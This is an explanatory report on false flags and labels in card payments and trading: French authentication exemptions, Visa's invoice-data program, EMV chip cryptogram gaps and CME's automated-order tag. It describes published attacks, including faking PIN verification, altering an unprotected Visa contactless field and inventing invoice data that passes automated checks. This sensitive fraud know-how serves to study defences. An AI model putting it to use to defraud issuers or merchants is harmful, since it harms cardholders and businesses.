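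In France, payments that went through 3-D Secure without strong authentication had less fraud than those with it, because the issuer sees each exemption request and can insist on authentication when a purchase looks risky. The payments it exempts are therefore the safer ones. The issuer has much less opportunity to screen payments made outside 3-D Secure.

None of these rates measures how many markings are false. If a shop marks a genuine customer's online order as a telephone order, the customer gets the goods and has no reason to complain. The false marking adds a legitimate payment to the telephone category and lowers its fraud rate. A thief who reads out a stolen card number over the phone raises the rate, even though the merchant marked the order correctly.

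Many of the merchant-initiated payments that banks count as fraud may be commercial disputes. Someone who forgets about a free trial, or denies having agreed to a subscription, may report the charge to the bank as fraudulent. The bank usually refunds it, and the payment is counted in the fraud statistics. The Banque de France wrote that such disputes could account for a significant portion of the reported fraud.

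That suggestion came from talks with merchants the observatory had singled out for high fraud, who would naturally rather blame forgetful customers than their own controls. The suggestion is still plausible, since people do lose track of subscriptions, and the OSMP repeated it in 2026. The observatory added that current refund procedures cannot satisfactorily identify customers who dispute a charge dishonestly. Nobody can yet say how much of the €222 comes from stolen cards, dishonest merchants or subscribers who changed their minds.

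### Linking a payment to an earlier agreement

Under the French plan, merchants should back up the merchant-initiated marking with evidence. For example, a customer who joins a gym online approves the future payments with strong authentication. The issuer then sends back a chaining reference, a string of letters and numbers that identifies this approval. The gym stores the reference and attaches it to every monthly charge. If the customer disputes a charge, the issuer can look up the agreement behind it.

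An issuer can spot a missing reference while deciding whether to approve the payment, because the field is empty. An invented reference fills the field, so the issuer can detect it only by looking for the matching authentication, which may have taken place years earlier. The Banque de France says issuers cannot do this in real time, so it asked them to gradually start checking afterwards. Until an issuer does so, a merchant that invents references is unlikely to be caught.

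Once the comparison is in place, however, an issuer can run it on every payment without sending out an inspector. The issuer first tells the merchant about any invalid references, so an honest business with faulty software can fix them. If the merchant doesn't, the issuer limits that merchant's merchant-initiated payments to the same amount as other unauthenticated internet payments. That limit is now one cent, so a gym that kept sending bad references could no longer collect its fees from that bank's customers. The penalty is larger for merchants that rely more on the marking, and no court or card network has to set a fine.

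A valid reference proves only that the customer once authenticated an agreement, not that the present charge falls under that agreement or that the customer was absent. For example, a customer with a monthly coffee subscription might return to the same online shop to buy a €400 coffee machine. The shop could falsely mark that purchase as merchant-initiated and attach the reference from the subscription, which would match a real authentication.

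To catch that, someone has to compare the charge with the terms of the agreement or with the merchant's line of business. The French plan does some of this for "priority" merchants. A merchant counts as a problem for an issuer in any month when its merchant-initiated payments produce more than €5,000 of fraud at a rate above 0.13%, or more than €10,000 at a rate above 0.05%. If it is a problem for at least three of the seven largest French issuers in four of the last six months, it has a month to agree an action plan with the Banque de France. If it doesn't, the issuers can take measures such as refusing its riskier payments. One stated purpose is to stop merchants from using the marking when the cardholder is present on the website. But the test relies on reported fraud, so it would miss a shop that mislabels purchases if its customers are happy with them. It could also flag a seller because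 many of its subscribers forgot they had signed up and reported the charges as fraud.

Adyen's *Mastercard Transaction Link Identifier (TLID)* (2026) describes a 22-character identifier for linking payments, which Mastercard began returning with every transaction in June. Merchants had to include it in merchant-initiated payments by 23 October, alongside the older identifier, and an issuer may decline a payment without it. For cards they had stored earlier, merchants could get the new identifier from the response to their next recurring charge. Because the merchant started that charge, the identifier alone doesn't show that the customer ever authenticated.

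### A falling limit on unauthenticated payments

France chose to make skipping authentication progressively less useful for ordinary internet purchases outside 3-D Secure. Its plan limits how much a merchant can charge to one card within 24 hours without authentication. With a €100 limit, a shop that had already charged €60 to a card could charge only €40 more in that period without authenticating the customer.

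The limit started at €500 on 10 June 2024. It fell to €250 in September and €100 in October, then to €50, €30 and €10 between February and April 2025. On 12 May 2025 it reached €1.01. The Banque de France temporarily allowed amounts up to €1 and told merchants to identify which of these requests were payments and which were only card checks. Since January 2026 the limit has been €0.01. Merchant-initiated payments with a valid reference do not count towards it, nor do purchases that the issuer recognises as strongly authenticated by other means, such as a mobile wallet.

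When an online payment exceeds the limit, the issuer usually sends a "soft decline", and the merchant can then resubmit the payment through 3-D Secure. The customer does not have to re-enter the card details but does have to authenticate, so a merchant that tried to avoid authentication ends up with it anyway. In Becker's terms, the measure mainly reduces the gain from lying, and it requires no proof that anyone lied.

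A merchant could respond by switching to a different false marking. Mail and telephone orders have their own limit of €500, so an online shop selling €80 shoes could still mark the sale as a telephone order. At first, whole sectors were exempt even from that limit, including hotels, airlines, insurers and telecoms companies. Issuers recognised these merchants by their category codes, which gave other merchants a reason to want one. The plan removes these exemptions by the end of 2026, except for catalogue sellers' orders on paper or by email, because no method exists for authenticating those orders.

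Merchants could also use an acquirer abroad, as the poker companies did. The plan at first covered only payments through acquirers in the EEA. Payments through acquirers outside the EEA made up 1% of the value of online card payments but 12% of the fraud, with a fraud rate of nearly 2%. The observatory has since extended the limit to these payments in stages. Since September 2026, the limit has been €500 for acquirers in the Americas, Asia and Oceania, where many merchants are less used to 3-D Secure.

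### What happened to fraud

The fraud rate on all French internet card payments fell by 20% in 2025, to €124 per €100,000. The OSMP credits its plan, and the details partly support this. Payments that were unauthenticated, outside 3-D Secure and not merchant-initiated fell by 22% as a share of internet payments. The fraud rate on those that remained hardly changed, going from €495 to €486 per €100,000. The limit evidently worked by moving purchases into safer channels, and did little to reduce fraud on the rest. But fraud on authenticated payments also fell, by about 8%, so some of the improvement might have happened without the plan.

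Merchant-initiated payments grew by 14% in value while fraud on them fell by 21%. The fraud rate dropped by 29%, from €314 to €222, although the text of the annual report gives the fall as 21%. Some merchants may have moved ordinary purchases into this category as the limit tightened elsewhere, which would have lowered the rate by adding legitimate payments. This can't fully explain the drop, because the amount of fraud also fell. The OSMP thinks its work with a few high-fraud merchants may have helped, and says that measures to secure these payments are not yet in general use.

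The fraud rate for mail and telephone orders rose from €271 to €322 because the value of the orders fell by 21%, while fraud on them fell by only 7%, from €40.4 million to €37.7 million. The observatory thinks customers probably moved to other ways of paying, including cards on the internet. The higher rate is not necessarily a sign of failure, since the same pattern would appear if shops had stopped passing off ordinary online purchases as telephone orders. Genuine customers would leave the category, and thieves with stolen card numbers would make up more of what remained.

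Some criminals may have moved to other kinds of payment, as the poker companies did when they turned to electronic cheques. French card fraud, including cash withdrawals, fell by 8.6% in 2025 to €475 million, while bank transfer fraud rose by 37% to €485 million. Much of the transfer fraud involved manipulating people into approving payments themselves. Total payment fraud rose by 3.8%.

### The cost to honest merchants

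Merchants that had never mislabelled a payment also had to change their systems. A subscription business, for example, had to store a reference for every customer and attach the right one to each charge. Issuers told the OSMP that many more merchant-initiated payments now carry valid references. The OSMP says some merchants still report problems with performance or with complicated types of sale, but it gives no figure for the legitimate sales they have lost.

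Merchants whose payments are disrupted by the plan can ask the Banque de France for an individual exception. They must show either that the fraud rate on the payments concerned is below 0.13% or that the plan has caused issuers to refuse more than 20% of their transactions. They must also describe what they are doing to prevent fraud and to comply. The Banque de France does not publish the list of exceptions, so outsiders cannot check whether it grants them consistently.

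Genuine telephone orders should soon be easier to tell apart from payments falsely marked as telephone orders. Card networks drew up specifications in early 2026 for authenticating telephone orders, and the observatory expected the first merchants to start using the method in the second half of the year. A customer who reads a card number to a hotel over the phone would receive a request in their banking app and approve it during the call. Orders confirmed this way are exempt from the €500 limit. If enough merchants adopt the method, the observatory intends to lower the limit for telephone orders without it, which would reduce the gain from false marking.

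The large French banking groups are due by the end of 2026 to let merchants show a subscription's price, frequency and end date in the window where the customer approves the agreement. Banks are also considering tools that would let customers see and manage their subscriptions in online banking. Both measures should reduce honest disputes and help issuers distinguish them from fraud.

### The new European rules

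The EU is replacing its payment rules with a new directive and a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. Parliament's economic committee approved the agreed Regulation by 50 votes to 2 in May (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The Council of member states adopted its position on both laws by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). Parliament's final approval comes after the Council adopts its position.

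The law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* explains that the Regulation sets out more precisely when strong authentication applies and clarifies the treatment of merchant-initiated transactions. This should help merchants that mislabel payments because they misunderstand the rules, but it will do less about merchants that mislabel them knowingly unless issuers also check the references behind the markings.

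## Invoice data invented to earn lower card fees

When a company pays a supplier by card, the supplier can pay a lower fee by sending invoice details with the payment. For years, American merchants and their payment companies earned this discount with made-up details about genuine purchases, because the fields had to be filled in but hardly had to be accurate. In 2025, Visa began making the discount conditional on automated checks.

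### Level 2 and Level 3 data

Every card payment carries Level 1 data, which is basic information such as the date and amount. Level 2 adds the sales tax and a reference such as an invoice number. Level 3 adds a line for each product, with its description, code, quantity and unit price, as well as any shipping charge or discount. *Visa tightens rules for commercial data incentives* (Musante and Smith, 2025) traces the extra levels to the 1990s, when Visa and Mastercard wanted to compete with American Express for business customers. A company can use the extra data to match card payments with invoices, prepare its tax returns and see what its staff bought.

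The merchant does the extra work, but the buyer and the buyer's bank benefit. The card networks therefore offered lower interchange, the fee the acquirer pays the issuer, on payments that included the data. According to Musante and Smith, the saving could exceed 1% of the payment.

### How filler became normal

A merchant could get the same discount without looking at its invoices. Payments Dive gives the examples of entering 1234 as the product code for every item and $10 as the tax on every sale.

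Often someone other than the merchant wrote the filler. Musante and Smith say acquirers frequently supplied it. Layton, who runs the fee-auditing firm Verisave, blames gateways, the software that passes payment details from a merchant to its processor, and processors that sent dummy invoice numbers. One gateway company, NMI, offers an "Automatic Level III" template, in which the merchant enters default values once and the gateway inserts them wherever a field is blank. Some fields can use the real order number or tax, so the result isn't always false, but a fixed product description will be wrong whenever the customer buys something else.

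Filler was evidently common, but nobody quoted here gives a percentage, and it could have been a quarter of the data or most of it. Musante and Smith say only that "much of" the Level 2 and Level 3 data was filler and that this was widely known. PYMNTS's *Why Messy Merchant Data Could Make B2B Payments More Expensive* (2026) describes an honour system in which gateways filled fields with zeros and audits were rare. Several of these accounts come from people who sell help with the new rules and so have a reason to stress the problem. But Eric Cohen, whose firm advises merchants on fees, also told Payments Dive that merchants had been taking advantage of the old system.

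Visa did examine some of the data before 2025. In a notice to banks and processors, Visa (2020) announced automated checks on Level 3 fields, including their arithmetic, and threatened penalties for breaking its rules. But the notice mainly described working with the senders to improve future data. It did not make the discount depend on passing the checks, so a merchant could fail them and still pay the lower rate.

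The issuer lost some interchange and received data that its customer, the buyer, couldn't use. The buyer had little reason to complain, since it had the goods and usually a proper invoice.

### Visa's Commercial Enhanced Data Program

Visa introduced its Commercial Enhanced Data Program in April 2025, starting with a 0.05% fee on payments that carried Level 2 or Level 3 data. It also sent acquirers reports on merchants whose data would fail the coming checks. Worldpay's *Visa Commercial Enhanced Data Program (CEDP)* (2025) told merchants to correct any failing data before 17 October. New rates, called Product 3, then replaced the old Level 3 rates, and only payments whose data passed the checks qualified for them.

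Visa divides merchants into verified and non-verified. BlueSnap, a payment company, says a merchant is verified if at least 90% of its payments with Level 2 or Level 3 data meet the standard during a review period. Verified merchants get the discount immediately. Others first pay the ordinary rate, and Visa reviews each payment after it settles. If the data pass, the merchant gets the difference back. The refund took 10 to 15 days at first, according to PayPal's *Visa's Commercial Enhanced Data Program*, and Visa planned to cut this to 7 to 12 days from March 2026.

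Visa stopped adding verified merchants in November 2025, less than five weeks after the new rates began, to revise its method for judging them. TabaPay's *Commercial Enhanced Data Program 2026 Update* (2026) says verification would resume on 24 February, but Merchant Cost Consulting's *Visa CEDP Verification Paused, But You Can Still Save on Interchange* (2026) reported that the pause was still in effect a month later. During the pause, non-verified merchants could still earn the discount one payment at a time.

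A verified merchant can lose its status if its data get worse. In 2026 Visa added a stronger sanction for merchants that consistently send poor data. Visa notifies the acquirer and excludes the merchant from the program, so the ordinary rate applies to all its payments. TabaPay says the 0.05% fee still applies if the merchant keeps sending the data. To return, the merchant must show that it has fixed the problem.

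The Level 2 discounts ended in April 2026, except for some fuel purchases on fleet cards. A merchant that reports only the sales tax amount now pays the ordinary rate.

### One invoice under the old and new rules

Suppose an office supplier sells 20 printer cartridges at $45 each. With $72 in sales tax and $28 for shipping, the invoice comes to $1,000. The buyer pays online with a corporate card.

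In its October 2025 fee schedule, Visa (2025) sets interchange for such a payment at 2.70% plus 10 cents, or 1.75% plus 10 cents if the payment qualifies for Product 3. According to PayPal, the old Level 3 rate was 1.90% plus 10 cents. The table uses the 2.70% rate for both periods and adds Visa's 50-cent program fee where it applies.

| Data sent with the payment | Cost before April 2025 | Cost under the new rules |
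|---|---|---|
| No invoice details | $27.10 | $27.10 |
| Accurate line items that pass | $19.10 | $18.10 |
| Accurate line items that fail because of a formatting error | $19.10 | $27.60 |
| Obvious filler | $19.10 | $27.60 |
| Invented line items that pass | $19.10 | $18.10 |

Before the program, obvious filler saved the supplier $8.00. Filler now costs it 50 cents, but invented data that pass the checks save it $9.00. The program has therefore slightly increased the reward for inventing convincing data.

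### Paying the discount after the check

Visa withholds the $9.50 interchange difference from a non-verified merchant until it has reviewed the data, so it doesn't have to prove that anyone lied or collect a fine. This works even against a shell company with no money to pay a penalty, because the company never receives the discount. An honest merchant gets its money a week or two late.

The weakness is that a failed attempt costs little. A supplier that invents its line items gains $9.00 if they pass and loses 50 cents if they fail. In Becker's formula, g is $9.00 and L is $9.50, because a supplier that is caught forgoes the gain and still pays the fee. Inventing data is therefore profitable unless the checks catch about 95% of it. Visa reviews every payment, so the share caught now depends on how good the checks are rather than how often Visa checks.

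Exclusion raises the penalty because a supplier with 1,000 such orders a month would lose $9,000 a month in discounts, even on orders with accurate data. However, TabaPay explains that exclusion applies to a merchant's account with a particular processor, so the merchant may still take part through another one. Verified status doesn't transfer, so a merchant that moves has to wait for its discounts again while Visa reviews its data.

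Verified merchants get their discounts before the review, so a lie by one of them is harder to undo. Dustin Magaziner, chief executive of the payment company PayBright, told Payments Dive that Visa would bill them later for data that failed the review. That works only if the merchant is still in business and able to pay. The 90% threshold also allows some bad data, which is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a merchant could use it to submit filler deliberately.

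### What merchants and their advisers complained about

Before the October deadline, Magaziner worried about what would happen if Visa's AI rejected accurate data. Merchants could appeal only for a short time after a payment, and he expected few to succeed. Cohen supported the crackdown but said most merchants who received the old discounts didn't know it was coming.

Layton spoke to a finance chief whose company paid more than $300,000 in extra fees in the second half of October 2025 after losing its discounts. PYMNTS reported that failed validation often raised costs on the affected payments by 40% to 50%. The rise from $19.10 to $27.60 in the cartridge example is about 45%. PYMNTS also reported that even small rounding differences could cause a failure.

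The sharpest complaint is about small-business cards, where accurate data now earn a much smaller discount than Visa first offered. In late 2025, a supplier that sent only the tax amount for a $1,000 payment on the lowest tier of these cards owed $19.10 in interchange. Since January 2026, a supplier owes $24.10 if it sends every line item and $26.60 if it sends no data. After Visa's fee, sending the line items saves $2.00. *Visa's Commercial Enhanced Data Program (CEDP)* (Kukuk, 2026) describes a large manufacturer whose annual card costs rose by about $8 million when the small-business Level 2 rates ended.

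That increase had nothing to do with false data, since honest merchants lost the same discount. It also gives merchants a reason to distrust the checks. Visa decides which data pass, its issuing banks collect more interchange when data fail, and Visa charges its own fee either way. But Visa needs merchants to keep accepting its cards, which limits how much it can demand of them.

PYMNTS's *Boost Says New Visa Rules Lower B2B Payment Costs* (2026) reported that Boost, which sells a business payments platform, had helped customers cut interchange by nearly 44%. The Product 3 rate would cut interchange on the cartridge order by only 35%, so Boost's figure probably includes very large invoices, which can qualify for even lower rates.

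In November 2026, Verisave's *93% of Audited Merchant Accounts Missed Visa CEDP Discounts* (2026) suggested that most merchants were still not getting the discounts. Verisave sells such audits, and merchants who suspect a problem are more likely to want one, so the figure may be much lower among all merchants. A merchant can also miss a discount without having sent false data, because its gateway dropped a field or because its processor failed to pass on the refund, a problem that Merchant Cost Consulting warned about in March.

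### What automated checks can establish

The error codes BlueSnap published show what Visa's system checks. Many concern format, such as an invalid date or a blank product code. Others concern arithmetic, since each line's total must equal the unit price times the quantity, minus any discount, and the lines, tax and shipping must add up to the amount charged. A few flag signs of filler, such as a tax amount that never changes, or a product description that is generic or repeats the merchant's name.

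None of the codes involves comparing the data with the actual invoice. If the supplier described its 20 cartridges as 30 desk lamps at $30 each, the goods would still come to $900, and the tax, shipping and total would stay the same. The data would be complete and plausible but false. A truthful supplier that misplaced a decimal point, however, would fail.

An honest merchant needs the error codes to find out why its data failed, but a processor that invents data can use them to improve its next attempt. Layton wrote in late 2025 that some processors and gateways had already switched to randomised fake data, and predicted that Visa would start catching it within about six months.

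Visa may well be able to catch some of the invented data, since its machine-learning system can look for patterns that the published codes don't describe. In Digital Transactions' *How to Tackle CEDP In the Age of Data* (2025), the consultant Cliff Gray argues that Visa has seen so much payment data that it can easily tell real business data from filler. For example, a processor that fills in random numbers might price the same cartridge at $45 on Monday and $310 on Tuesday. But Gray gives no error rates, and a more careful processor could invent a small catalogue with stable prices and choose items that add up to each payment. Visa would then have to notice that the merchant sold something else.

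The buyer knows what it ordered, so it could spot false line items at once. An issuer could ask its business customers to check the line items against their invoices for a random sample of payments. But the buyers would need some reward, since they already have their goods and gain nothing from reporting, for example, that the card record lists cartridges as lamps.

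## Chip-card flags that the cryptography did not protect

Visa's automated checks cannot compare an invoice description with the invoice itself. Chip cards allow a stricter test, because the chip can prove to the issuer that it took part in a payment and that certain fields have not changed since. Criminals and researchers have still had false flags accepted, either because the issuer did not run the test or because the test did not cover the flag.

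### How a chip produces a cryptogram

Chip cards follow EMV, a standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. For each payment the chip computes a cryptogram, a short code that only the card and its issuer can produce. *The EMV Standard* (Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo, 2020) describes the calculation, which is outlined below.

1. The shop's terminal sends the card the details of the payment, such as the amount, currency and date, with a random number it has just generated.
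2. The card adds data of its own, including a counter that rises by one with every payment.
3. From the counter and a secret master key, the card derives a key for this payment. The issuer holds the same master key.
4. Using that key, the card computes an eight-byte cryptogram from the chosen fields.
5. The terminal forwards the fields and the cryptogram to the issuer, which repeats the calculation and compares the results.

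If someone changes £40 to £400 on the way, the issuer's calculation gives a different code and the issuer can decline the payment. Eight bytes allow about 18 billion billion codes, so guessing the right one is impractical. The random number and the counter are there to stop a thief from reusing an old cryptogram.

The terminal cannot check the cryptogram because it does not have the key, whereas anyone with the public key can check a digital signature. Many cards can also produce a signature for the terminal, but the fields it covers depend on the card and the settings.

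The card stores a list of the fields the terminal should supply for calculating the cryptogram. A field left out of that calculation can still be sent with the payment, and the issuer may rely on it, but changing the field will not invalidate the cryptogram.

### Chip payments from cards without chips

In October 2014 at least three American financial institutions reported fraudulent payments from Brazil on card numbers stolen from retailers, mainly Home Depot. Every payment was flagged as a chip-card payment. The flag was false, because the banks had not yet begun sending their customers chip cards, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2014).

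A small bank in New England faced $120,000 of these charges in less than two days. It blocked $80,000, but the processor that approved payments when the bank's main systems were offline let the other $40,000 through. Mastercard at first insisted that someone had used real chip cards. The bank said Mastercard officials later told it that thieves in control of a payment terminal had more likely put stolen card numbers into data from a genuine chip payment. Mastercard did not comment to KrebsOnSecurity, so this account is second-hand.

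A cryptogram from one card does not work for another, because the second card's issuer would check it with a different key. Any issuer that ran this check would have rejected the payments. The New England bank could have rejected them without cryptography, since its records showed that none of its cards had a chip. Its processor, which Mastercard had not yet certified to handle chip payments, evidently did not check for this.

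Avivah Litan, a fraud analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that banks in Canada had seen the same fraud some months earlier. One lost a fairly large amount of money because it wasn't checking the cryptograms or the counters, and Litan thought the criminals knew this.

In her view, they also knew that banks relaxed their other fraud controls for chip payments. The computer scientist Gutmann (2014) also argued, in *EMV as a fraud enabler*, that banks' systems checked these payments less because everyone assumed they were secure. An unchecked chip flag could therefore leave a bank worse off than no flag, since the bank might have examined an ordinary magnetic-stripe payment more closely.

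The chip flag also left the issuing bank with the whole loss from a fraudulent payment. After ordinary counterfeit fraud, the bank could recover some of its loss through Visa and Mastercard if it showed that the card data came from a breach at a particular retailer. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) reported that by April 2015 criminals were selling a service to help others commit the chip-flag fraud.

An issuer could close the gap itself by checking cryptograms properly and declining chip payments on cards without chips. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) now deal with part of the problem. When Mastercard approves payments for an unavailable issuer, the issuer must have the cryptograms checked for all its chip card programmes, and it is liable for whatever Mastercard approves. As worded, the rule would not have helped the New England bank, which had no chip card programme.

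### "PIN verified" after a wrong PIN

When a customer typed a PIN in a British shop in 2010, the terminal sent it to the card, which compared it with the stored PIN and reported whether they matched. No cryptography protected this reply. *Chip and PIN is Broken*, by Murdoch, Drimer and colleagues, showed that a device between the card and the terminal could report a match for any PIN without passing the PIN to the card. The terminal then printed "Verified by PIN" on the receipt, and the issuer approved the payment. The researchers made such payments with cards from every major British bank.

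These payments had valid cryptograms because the genuine card computed them in the normal way. The cryptogram also covered the terminal's report on the cardholder check. But that report mainly recorded failures, so a report with no failures could mean either that the PIN was right or that nobody had asked for one.

| Party | What its data showed | What it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | The card had accepted the PIN | The card's own record, in a format meant only for the issuer |
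| Card | No PIN had arrived | The method the terminal had recorded |
| Issuer | The card had not checked a PIN, and the terminal had reported no failure | A reliable statement of the method the terminal had recorded |

To the issuer, this looked like a plausible payment at a terminal that could not take PINs. The British standard for messages between merchants and acquirers also required a field stating how the terminal had verified the cardholder. Issuers could have detected the attack by comparing this field with the card's record, but the experiments showed that they were not doing so. Murdoch and colleagues suggested that the data might get lost between the acquirer and the issuer, or that so many terminals filled in the field wrongly that a comparison would have raised too many false alarms. The cryptogram usually did not cover the field, so a corrupt shop employee might also have altered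 it.

The false record mattered most to people whose cards had been stolen. Under the liability shift that British banks had introduced, the merchant paid for a disputed transaction if it had accepted a signature, and the customer paid if the records showed a PIN. Banks told victims that a thief could not have used the card without the PIN, so the victims must have been careless or lying. In one 2009 case, the bank and a government-approved adjudicator both relied on the words "Verified by PIN" on the merchant's receipt.

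The card's own record would have been better evidence, but banks almost always refused to release it to the researchers, who were helping some of the victims. One customer got a refund because the merchant's receipts happened to include the terminal's report, which showed that the shop had accepted a signature. The bank had recorded that the thief used the PIN, so its records were wrong in that case even without an attack.

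Murdoch and colleagues say the flaw may explain some refused refunds, but nobody knows how many. Criminals seem to have used it to steal about €600,000 in France and Belgium in 2010 and 2011, according to Basin and colleagues.

Issuers were in the best position to compare the two records, but the liability shift gave them little reason to, because they could often charge the customer instead. In 2014, by contrast, the bank that failed to check a cryptogram lost its own money.

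Stronger cryptography on the same fields would not have fixed the flaw. Banks were planning to add a digital signature to the last stage of the payment, but the attack did not change that stage's inputs or outputs, so the signature would also have been valid. A possible repair was to have the card request the verification method the terminal had named and include it in the cryptogram. Banks would have needed years to replace their cards, and the researchers had seen only one card that requested this field.

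Another option was to send the encrypted PIN to the issuer, as cash machines already did, so that the issuer could check it without needing a flag from the shop. British shop terminals did not support this at the time. The researchers had seen no fix almost three months after telling the industry about the flaw.

Including the field does not help if nothing acts on it. Basin and colleagues later tested three Mastercard cards and found that the cards completed the payment even when the terminal's record of the cardholder check contradicted the cards' own record.

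It was also unclear who was responsible for the comparison. Ross Anderson, one of the paper's four authors, complained that the various specifications set rules but "none take responsibility for listing what back-end checks are needed" (quoted in Schneier on Security, *Man-in-the-Middle Attack Against Chip and PIN*, 2010). Hundreds of issuers therefore made the same mistake separately. When people in the industry blamed the issuers, the issuers referred the researchers to the card networks and trade associations.

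### A Visa contactless field outside the cryptogram

The EMV specification runs to more than 2,000 pages, and an attack can depend on details in several volumes. Basin and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, spent over six months turning it into a formal model. They then analyzed the model with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a security property against an attacker who can read, block and change every message between the card and the terminal. If the property does not hold, Tamarin can produce an example attack.

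Earlier models had treated the terminal and the bank as one party, which wrongly implied that the terminal could check everything the bank could. The new model separated them and covered 40 combinations of settings. The most serious flaw it revealed was in Visa's contactless payments.

In these payments, the card sends the terminal a field that specifies how to verify the cardholder. For a large purchase with a plastic card, this field normally requires a PIN. In the configuration that shops commonly used, neither the cryptogram nor a signature covered the field. Someone with a stolen card could therefore alter the field in transit to make the terminal record that a phone had already verified its owner, for example by fingerprint. The terminal would then not require a PIN, and the issuer would receive a valid cryptogram from a genuine card.

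The researchers confirmed this in real shops with their own cards. They made one payment of about $190 in front of a cashier, who had no reason to be suspicious because many customers pay by phone.

Mastercard cards also indicate whether they support verification by phone, but in a field that the cryptogram covers. If an attacker changed that field, the issuer would calculate a different cryptogram and the payment would fail. An issuer that checked cryptograms equally carefully on both networks would still catch the change only on the Mastercard payment.

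A particular network's version of the standard may leave a field unprotected even if the general standard protects it. Basin and colleagues describe an earlier attack in which Galloway and Yunusov altered a different field, which the terminal uses to request verification. The EMV documents include this field in the cryptogram, but Visa's formula omitted it, at least on the cards tested.

The researchers in the ETH experiments paid for what they bought, so nobody lost money. In a real theft, the terminal's record would show a verified cardholder, and the victim might struggle to get a refund, as the British customers did. Basin and colleagues argue that the banks, Visa or the body that runs the standard should be liable for such payments, rather than customers or merchants.

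The team proposed that terminals request and check the card's digital signature on payments that go to the issuer for approval. With this setting, the signature protects the verification field. Modern cards could already produce the signature, so only the terminals' software had to change. None of the more than ten shop terminals the team tried used this setting. The team told Visa about the flaw in April 2020, and it was still not fixed when the paper appeared. According to the paper, Visa had also shown no intention of fixing the flaws behind the earlier attack.

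The analysis also found an attack on terminals that can approve small payments without contacting the issuer. With certain cards, an attacker could replace the cryptogram with a false one, which the terminal cannot check. The issuer would later detect the false cryptogram and refuse to pay, but the customer would already have left with the goods, so the merchant would bear the loss. The researchers did not test this in shops because doing so would have been fraud. The risk was also minor in practice, since none of the more than 30 payments they made was approved without contacting the issuer.

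A proof about the design does not cover badly built equipment. The Tamarin model assumes that terminals generate unpredictable random numbers, but an earlier study by Bond and colleagues found cash machines whose numbers were fairly predictable. Criminals could exploit this to obtain genuine cryptograms in advance and use them later.

### Coverage and checking

Cryptography can protect a flag only if it covers the flag itself and someone checks the result before acting on it. In 2014 a valid cryptogram would have been good evidence of a real chip, but some banks approved payments without checking for one. A bank could check every cryptogram and still miss the change to Visa's contactless field, because the cryptogram did not cover that field. The wrong PIN in 2010 was accepted because the cryptogram usually did not cover the terminal's report and issuers did not compare that report with the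 card's record.

A missing check is easier to fix. An issuer can add it to its own systems and protect its own accounts without anyone else's agreement. That does little for other banks, because thieves usually hold card numbers from many issuers and can try them all. They will concentrate on any bank that still doesn't check the cryptogram, even if it is the only one left.

Extending the cryptographic coverage usually requires new cards or new terminal software, and the companies that must pay for the change may not be the ones losing money. Murdoch and colleagues thought that only issuers, not acquirers or terminal makers, had a real incentive to fix security failures. They therefore looked for repairs that issuers could make alone, even though changing the terminals might have been more direct.

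A cryptogram, like a signature, can be valid even when a field it covers is false. If a casino's terminal sent a florist's merchant category code and the card included it in the calculation, the cryptogram would still be valid.

### An online flag that needs proof

Online card payments carry an e-commerce indicator, a two-digit code that shows whether the cardholder authenticated. For Visa, 05 means authenticated, 06 means the merchant attempted authentication, and 07 means not authenticated, according to Cybersource's *Payer Authentication Values*. Merchants have reason to want 05 because it generally shifts fraud losses to the issuer.

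The code normally comes from the issuer's authentication server, but it passes through the merchant's systems before entering the payment request. Broadcom's *What are the ECI Values for Visa and MasterCard?* explains that the merchant chooses the code in some cases, such as when authentication was unavailable. A merchant could easily write 05 on an unauthenticated payment.

The networks therefore require proof that the customer authenticated. The issuer's server generates a cryptographic value unique to each authentication, and the merchant must send it with the payment. Code 06 also comes with a value, which Visa supplies if the issuer does not support the system.

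If the value is missing or invalid, Mastercard treats the payment as if its authentication service had not been used, according to TabaPay's *Mastercard UCAF Collection Downgrade Indicator*. Visa also downgrades a payment when bad data prevent it from validating the value. The payment may still go through, but the merchant is liable for it, according to Cybersource's *ccAuthReply_cavvResponseCode*. The merchant can accept that risk, or cancel the approval and ask the customer to authenticate again.

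The network can withhold the benefit without proving that anyone lied, as it can with Visa's discount for invoice data. An honest merchant whose software drops the value can still make the sale, but it takes on a risk that the issuer should have carried.

Visa later extended the value to cover the indicator itself, the merchant's name and the purchase amount, as described in *CAVV Version 7 Required for Use with EMV 3DS* (2020). The new version became compulsory for payments using the current form of 3-D Secure in October 2020 in the Americas and Europe, and in April 2021 elsewhere. If a customer authenticates a €20 purchase and the merchant attaches the value to a €200 payment, an issuer that checks the amount can now notice the difference.

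The second condition does not always hold, even here. Cybersource lists one result for an issuer that does not take part in the checks and another for an issuer that returned no answer. In both cases the merchant may have sent a valid value that nobody confirmed. Mastercard's rules reduce this gap for accounts enrolled in its authentication service. When Mastercard approves payments on behalf of an unavailable issuer, the issuer must have these values checked, unless it already uses a separate Mastercard service for that.

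A valid value shows that the issuer's server recorded an authentication, but a fraudster may have tricked the customer into approving the payment. The value also does not stop merchants from passing off online purchases as telephone orders. These merchants do not claim that the customer authenticated, so the network has no reason to expect a value from them.

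## Tags on automated orders in financial markets

CME Group, an American company, runs exchanges for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something, such as oil or gold, at a set price on a later date. Traders on these exchanges must mark every electronic order as manual or automated. This mark is the existing label most similar to an AI-agent flag, because the trader's side writes it and it records whether a person or a machine placed the order. German and EU rules go further and require firms to identify the algorithm.

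### CME's manual or automated tag

The mark is tag 1028 in FIX, a common format for trading messages. CME Group's exchanges have required it since June 2011 and wrote it into their Rule 536.B in October 2012, according to the group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012). A value of 0 means automated and 1 means manual. According to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, the system rejects any other value, and audits check whether a permitted value is correct.

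CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines an order as automated if a computer generates it, routes it, or both, "without human intervention". An order is manual if a person enters it directly, typically with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. Traders who type in orders and also use software that automatically places related ones must mark the typed orders 1 and the automated orders 0.

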